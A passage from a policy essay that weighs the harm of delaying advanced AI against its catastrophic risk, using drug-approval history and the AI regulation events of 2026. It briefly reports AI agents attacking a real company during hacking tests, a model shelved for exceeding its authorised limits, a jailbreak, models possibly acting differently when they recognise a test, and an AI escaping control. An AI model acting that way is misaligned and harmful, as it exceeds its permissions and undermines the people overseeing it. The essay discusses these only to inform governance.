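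The use of force matters, but so does how close the help was to reaching patients. The gunman blocks an existing treatment that a surgeon is willing to give to a particular patient. Some cases of drug lag are similar. For example, patients waited seven months for timolol after a trial had shown that it saved lives. If a law kept a proven AI test for cancer from patients who wanted it, their complaint would be nearly as strong. Pausing the training of the next general-purpose model is closer to forcing the scientist to retire, because it prevents people from making something that might later help them find a cure.

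The surgeon example also leaves out the reason for the pause. If the operation had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the hospital, a guard who stopped it would be protecting the other patients. The patient on the table might die as a result, and the guard would owe that patient an explanation, but few people would call the guard a killer.

If it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them, that distinction on the whole favours delay. An AI system that killed everyone would plainly harm them, and its makers would have caused that harm by launching it. Someone who cares only about outcomes can ignore the distinction and compare the expected deaths.

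Andreessen's charge of murder therefore fails even if some delays harm people. Officials who pause AI because they fear it will kill people are trying to save lives, and if they are right about the risk, the pause prevents more deaths than it causes. They could still be negligent if they kept a working medicine or test from patients without good evidence of danger.

### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

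Doctors must explain the risks of a drug trial before patients join, and patients can refuse. Those who agree risk mainly their own lives. A company that launches advanced AI would put everyone's life at risk, including people who have never heard of the company.

Häggström compares this to a taxi ride. A bridge over a canal has begun to lift, and the driver asks his passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sensible passengers say no. Häggström adds that the driver at least asked, while Altman has sought permission from hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives his products might endanger. Häggström acknowledges that the benefits of AI are much larger than saving five minutes, but AI also puts far more people at risk.

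The medical rule can't simply be extended to everyone, because if each person could veto a project that affected them, nobody could build a power station. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks consent should be called informed consent only if people have a right to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he puts the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

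Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a risk to others cannot settle the matter by itself, because people impose such risks all the time. Drivers may run somebody over, and anyone who talks to a friend may pass on the flu. Once we accept some of these risks without asking permission, we have to discuss how large each risk is.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no risk to others is ever acceptable. But about 1 in 9,000 Americans died on the roads in 2015, so even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is about 90 times the yearly risk that people accept from traffic. Drivers also gain from being allowed to drive, and voters can change traffic laws after seeing the results, which they could not do after an AI catastrophe.

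Delay also lacks unanimous consent. A woman with a fatal disease has not agreed to wait ten years for AI that might have cured her, and if she dies because of the delay, she too has lost everything. Companies would have to launch at once if she could veto delay, and could never launch if her healthy neighbour could veto the launch. A government therefore cannot get consent in the medical sense for either choice.

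With drugs, this conflict is often avoidable. The US Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening illnesses take some drugs the FDA has not approved, and nobody else has to take them. Superintelligence can't be launched only for those who want it. But a government that paused advanced AI could still pay for faster trials and let dying patients try medicines that existing AI had helped to design.

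We still have a reason to treat imposing a delay differently from imposing the risk of a launch, because most people could vote again with better information after a temporary delay, but nobody could after a catastrophe. This reason is weaker if the delay lasts decades, since many of those who wanted to launch would die before the next vote.

### The interests of the old and the sick

People who are old or ill have the most to gain from speed. Suppose again that the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. People aged 80 have about a 6% chance of dying each year in their early eighties, so by the launch rule they would do best to launch in two or three years, when the risk is still nearly 40%. People aged 30 would do best to wait about 22 years, until the risk is about 5%, because their chance of dying would still be only about 0.6% a year in their early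 fifties. Since half of the world's people are in their early thirties or younger, a majority voting in its own interest would choose a date that most of today's old people would not live to see.

A government that gives extra weight to the worst off has to decide whether the old are worse off than the young. Bostrom gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who both have a condition that will kill them at 30, and one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old has lived fewer years, but that doesn't seem to give the child a stronger claim to the dose. Bostrom concludes that total lifespan is a better measure of how fortunate someone is than the years they have already lived.

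By that measure, old people in rich countries are worse off than the young, who can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. This gives them an interest in an early launch, provided the new treatments reach them soon afterwards. If rich countries received the treatments decades earlier, people in poor countries would face the same risk of catastrophe but gain much less.

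Old people also care about the young. A grandmother may prefer a later launch because her grandchildren have so much to lose. Bostrom points out that her grandchildren may want an earlier one to save her, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He may be right that the concern runs both ways, but he has no evidence that it is equally strong. Many parents would give up their own remaining years to protect a child, and would not want the child to take a large risk for them.

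### What people say in surveys

Häggström doubts that the public would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would think the question was mad.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults a simpler question for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

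The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults specifically about AI more capable than people. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% thought nobody should develop such AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

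The wording of the questions limits what these answers can show. Someone could choose Gallup's first option because they worry about their personal data, without thinking about extinction. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban, and asking for proof doesn't let respondents say how much risk they would accept. Neither question included how many people might die because of a delay.

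Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, since they may misjudge the risk or give the answer that sounds respectable. Asking them more specific questions would be a better response than deciding for them, which Häggström calls a kind of paternalism. One such question is whether they would accept a two-year delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point but postponed a cure for cancer.

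The surveys are fairly good evidence that most American adults would refuse consent to a launch without strong safety rules, but they do not show how long those people would wait. American adults are only about 3% of the world's population, so their answers fall far short of the worldwide majority that Häggström wants, whether for a launch or a delay.

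## Would an approval agency for AI err towards delay?

About four in five Americans in Gallup's survey wanted to keep safety rules for AI even if that means AI develops more slowly. Strict rules would probably need an agency to enforce them, and critics of the FDA think such an agency would hold useful products back for too long, even if its officials knew how many people the delay was killing. The question became practical in May 2026, when a senior White House official compared vetting new AI models to approving drugs.

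### Why officials might be too cautious

The critics argue that officials get blamed for the victims of a bad drug but not for those of a late one, as the story of Tommy illustrated. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, even when the harm is equal.

The effect can be added to the approval rule from Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation. Suppose officials expect *b* times as much blame for harm from a bad drug as for the same harm from a late one. They will approve the drug only if

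*p* × *c*₂ > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *c*₁

where *p* is the chance that the drug works, and *c*₂ and *c*₁ are again the harms of rejecting a good drug and approving a useless one. If *b* is 10, they will want a 50% chance that a drug for pancreatic cancer works, when a 9% chance would be enough for the patients. For prostate cancer they will want 93% instead of 58%. The 10 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *b*.

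Asking for more evidence is also safe for the official, and the company pays for the extra study.

Fear of blame for bad drugs may well make officials cautious, but it doesn't explain why the FDA's speed has changed so much, since a bad drug still has more visible victims than a late one. Reviews became faster after Congress introduced user fees and deadlines in 1992, and the agency later approved many drugs before European regulators did. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that many observers now consider European drug regulation stricter than American.

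### Agencies can suffer from being slow

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied drugs approved just before a deadline, argues instead in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power depends on its reputation with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, drug companies, patients and Congress. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, but so can keeping a promising drug from patients if enough people are watching.

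AIDS is the clearest example. People with the disease knew that they were likely to die, and many knew which experimental drugs they wanted. They organised, and more than 1,000 people protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988. Later that month the agency published rules, which it had begun drafting before the protest, to speed up the testing of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. In 1992 it created a route for approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer. Carpenter and Ezell observe that in some fields the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on this kind of evidence.

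The two accounts can be reconciled, because in both of them officials respond to the victims they hear about. AIDS patients drew public attention to the deaths caused by delay, whereas people who died of a second heart attack in the 1970s mostly did not know that a beta blocker might have saved them. If so, an agency would be slowest with drugs for patients who are scattered or unaware of what they are missing.

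People who would benefit from AI's future cures are more like the heart patients. Nobody can yet name the drug that a delayed model would have helped discover, so nobody can protest outside an agency to demand it. But AI companies and their customers would notice a delay immediately. An AI agency would probably hear a lot about lost sales and competition from China, and very little from the people whose deaths the drug-lag argument is about.

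Fear of blame would also do little to make officials careful about an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to blame them. By contrast, Congress could question them if a model they had approved shut down a power grid. Officials would still want to avoid the larger catastrophe, since they and their families would die too. But an agency that acted mainly to avoid blame might be too strict about embarrassing accidents and too relaxed about errors that could kill everyone.

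### "Just like an FDA drug"

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. It gave the model only to selected companies so they could strengthen their defences. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the government was considering an executive order about such models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies should release such models after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

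The government had hardly any capacity to do this. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had about 30 staff and had done 40 evaluations, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon played down Hassett's comparison and promised that Trump would keep empowering innovators, not bureaucracy.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to Trump in the hours before. Trump said that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Yet the draft asked companies only to give the government voluntary access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and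 it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

The order he signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30 and kept a clause stating that nothing in it authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. That month, a writer for Just Security pointed out that the administration could not have imposed a licence by order anyway without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

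Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all its customers. The company believed that the government had acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find too. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 then returned to general use, but Mythos 5 returned only to a vetted group of American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

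The White House then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which went to only a small group of partners on 26 June. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime that Congress never authorised. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

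The administration finished its voluntary review framework in August, but it was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

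A simple bias towards delay does not explain these events. In about three weeks, the same administration abandoned a voluntary order because it might slow companies down, and then forced two models off the market. Carpenter's account fits better, since executives and the rivalry with China pushed the White House towards the first decision and fear of hacking pushed it towards the second. However, his theory is about an established agency with a reputation to protect, whereas a president and his staff made these decisions.

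Nobody outside the government can tell whether withdrawing Fable 5 was a mistake. Anthropic had an interest in calling the danger minor, and officials did not publish their evidence. Görgen contrasts this secrecy with the FDA, which publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The draft order would have given the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose evaluations are classified. Secrecy would weaken the pressures that both theories describe, because outsiders could not easily blame an agency for a careless approval or a needless delay without seeing its reasons.

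### Two essays on an FDA for AI

Hassett's remark prompted the essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which applies the drug-lag argument directly to AI models. Its main example is the late approval of beta blockers, and it also cites the AIDS protest and the FDA's slow handling of Covid tests. It attributes the agency's caution to the same unequal blame and warns that delaying a leading AI model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because the model has uses across the economy.

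That last point is a good one. The FDA can approve a drug for one disease and refuse it for another, but a government that withholds a general-purpose model because it is good at hacking also withholds it from hospitals and laboratories. This happened to Fable 5's customers in June. The essay also reasonably argues that start-ups and universities, unlike big companies, often cannot afford lawyers and long waits.

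Its comparison of timescales is weaker. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to get from discovery to approval with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models stay in use. But research and trials take up most of those years, and nobody proposed testing AI models for that long. A 30-day review would use 7 to 10% of such a model's useful life, and the 90-day review in the first draft would use 20 to 30%.

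The essay considers cyberattacks and other "dangerous uses" of a mostly safe tool. It recommends voluntary testing, a rapid response to particular threats, and early access for the people who defend computer systems. These measures are sensible if society can recover from the harm. The essay says that any safety evaluation must count the lives lost to delay, but it never weighs those lives against the risk of a one-time catastrophe. Suppose a 30-day review postponed every later medical advance by 30 days. If AI prevents 10% of deaths, about 510,000 more people would die, and the review would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 16,000 to break even. The essay gives no reason to think that the review would fall short of this.

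Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the opposite case, that review before release should be compulsory. Its author works for Mike Posner of New York University, who had proposed something like an FDA for AI. The article concedes that AI is harder to test than a drug and confines the argument to hacking, where the tests are better because a model either can or cannot exploit a given software flaw. The June order already told the NSA to develop such tests, but the article objects that companies may ignore them. A voluntary system does nothing about a reckless developer, or about one that cooperates today and stops next year.

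This is a strong argument for making some tests compulsory, but the tests would not settle whether to release the model. People who defend computer systems want a model that finds flaws, just as attackers do. Testing what a model can do also doesn't show what it will do. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so it already had reason to think they could hack, but it had not expected them to target a real company.

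Neither essay is mainly about the catastrophe that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A compulsory test of an AI's hacking ability might help to prevent it, since an AI that wanted to escape human control would probably need to break into computers, but the test would not show whether the AI wanted to escape.

### What drug approval relies on

Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regulation gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself. Most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the regulator's final decision. The table summarises the conditions that make approval regulation work for drugs and the problems they see with advanced AI.

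| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule stays the same after approval | Developers and users can change a model by training it further or connecting it to other software |
| Identifiable companies | Each drug has a known sponsor | The leading developers are few and known, but many other firms adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Reviewers know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how common they are | Nobody has established indicators of catastrophic risk, and some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined |
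| Observable testing | Companies register drugs before human trials, and outside doctors and statisticians take part | Developers test models privately and have reasons to share little |
| Observable development | Insurers, doctors and the police make it hard to sell an unlicensed medicine | A company could develop a model in secret or abroad, though the largest training runs need data centres that others can detect |

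Carpenter and Ezell see enforcing the rules and measuring the risk as the two greatest obstacles. Events since 2024 suggest that enforcement may be easier than they feared, at least while a few American companies lead the field. The Commerce Department named two models in a letter, and Anthropic disabled them almost at once. Withdrawing a model that had been released for download, or one from a foreign company, would be much harder.

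Close supervision would take far more people than the government now has. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, about 2,000 for every member of CAISI's staff in May 2026.

Measuring the risk remains the harder problem. A drug trial can show how often a known side effect occurs among thousands of similar patients. Researchers can run an AI model thousands of times, but they cannot observe thousands of AI catastrophes. They also cannot be sure that a model would behave the same way if it did not recognise the test. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, so the results were falsely reassuring.

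The timing of approval also matters. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves can steal a model before its release. The agent incidents of 2026 happened during testing and training, so requiring a licence for release would not have prevented them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need permission for a large training run. That would address the danger earlier, but regulators would have to judge a system that did not exist yet.

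Such poor evidence would make an agency more likely both to refuse safe models and to approve dangerous ones, and the rules and the politics would decide which error was more common. An agency that took Hassett's phrase literally would have to refuse every model, because nobody can prove a model safe against dangers that nobody can list. An agency under pressure from companies might instead approve every model that passed the few tests available.

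Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems are permanent. The FDA began in 1906 with no power to refuse a drug, and its methods took most of a century to develop. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an earlier draft, suggests trying parts of the system first, partly because rules about AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. The published paper adds a warning that the worst harms could arrive while regulators are still learning.

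### When developers decide

Without an approval agency, developers decide when to release a model, apart from occasional interventions such as the one in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls that intervention arbitrary but agrees with its premise that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears.

Developers bear only a tiny share of a catastrophic risk. On Jones's figures, a model with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would cost each American about $10,000. The total for the staff of a 5,000-person company would be $50 million, which the company might easily recover from a successful launch, but the total for 340 million Americans would be $3.4 trillion. A company that considered only its own staff would therefore accept risks that the country should refuse.

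This does not quite prove that developers will move too fast, because they do not receive all the benefits either. If a model helps cure a cancer, most of the gain goes to patients. A company that considered only its profits would give too little weight both to the lives lost by waiting and to the risk of launching.

Competition pushes companies to launch sooner. Suppose two companies are a month apart in developing the same model. If the leader launches without waiting for its rival, patients get the resulting cures at most a month earlier, but the leader may win customers for years. Being first is therefore worth much more to the company than to the public. Each company also knows that if it waits, its rival may launch anyway, leaving most of the danger in place.

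Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Transformer cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had asked Anthropic to hold back its new models, failed to persuade the company, and then resorted to export controls.

But developers also held things back that year, sometimes at considerable cost. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April, before the government ordered it to do anything. In August OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised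 limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that companies do not always choose speed. The shelved release is the best evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. The training pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies.

Developers had selfish reasons for caution too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious attack by one of its models could have frightened investors and customers. By August both companies had seen the government take models off the market. Like FDA officials, they had reason to fear harm that people could trace to them. That fear encourages care with models that might attack a company or a power grid, but it gives developers no extra reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue them.

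The pauses were also short, and one company can't easily stop for much longer while its rivals continue. Amodei asked for a slowdown across the industry partly for this reason. An agency that made every company wait the same time would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among the companies it could regulate.

Developers deciding about a catastrophic risk are probably biased towards releasing too early, the opposite of the bias towards delay that the drug-lag argument attributes to regulators. This bias is less clear for smaller dangers, where lawsuits and lost customers give companies good reasons to be careful. For those dangers, an agency might add delay without adding much safety.

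### What happens if reviewers run out of time

Congress had not passed an AI law by October 2026, but several proposals would give the government formal power to hold models back. They differ most in what happens when a model's safety is uncertain.

Anthropic's draft bill leans furthest towards release. Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that developers would have to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. The government could block a model only with a judge's approval and if there was an imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A drug company has to show that its product is safe, but under this bill the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, which is difficult if the evidence is poor. A judge might not call a 1% chance of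 human extinction imminent, even though it amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework puts the burden on the developer. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) explains that developers could not release their most powerful models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met federal standards. This is closer to the 1962 drug law, and it carries the same risk of delay if the auditors are slow or the standards are impossible to meet.

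The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, falls in between. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The American drug law of 1938 worked in much the same way.

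A deadline of this kind prevents officials from delaying a model for years by asking for one more study. But reviewers are most likely to run out of time on the models they find hardest to understand, which may be the most dangerous. Carpenter's finding about drugs approved just before a deadline suggests this worry is realistic. Regulators could withdraw those drugs when the problems appeared, but for a model that might cause a catastrophe, it would be safer to let the deadline pass without a release, and to give the agency enough staff to make this rare.
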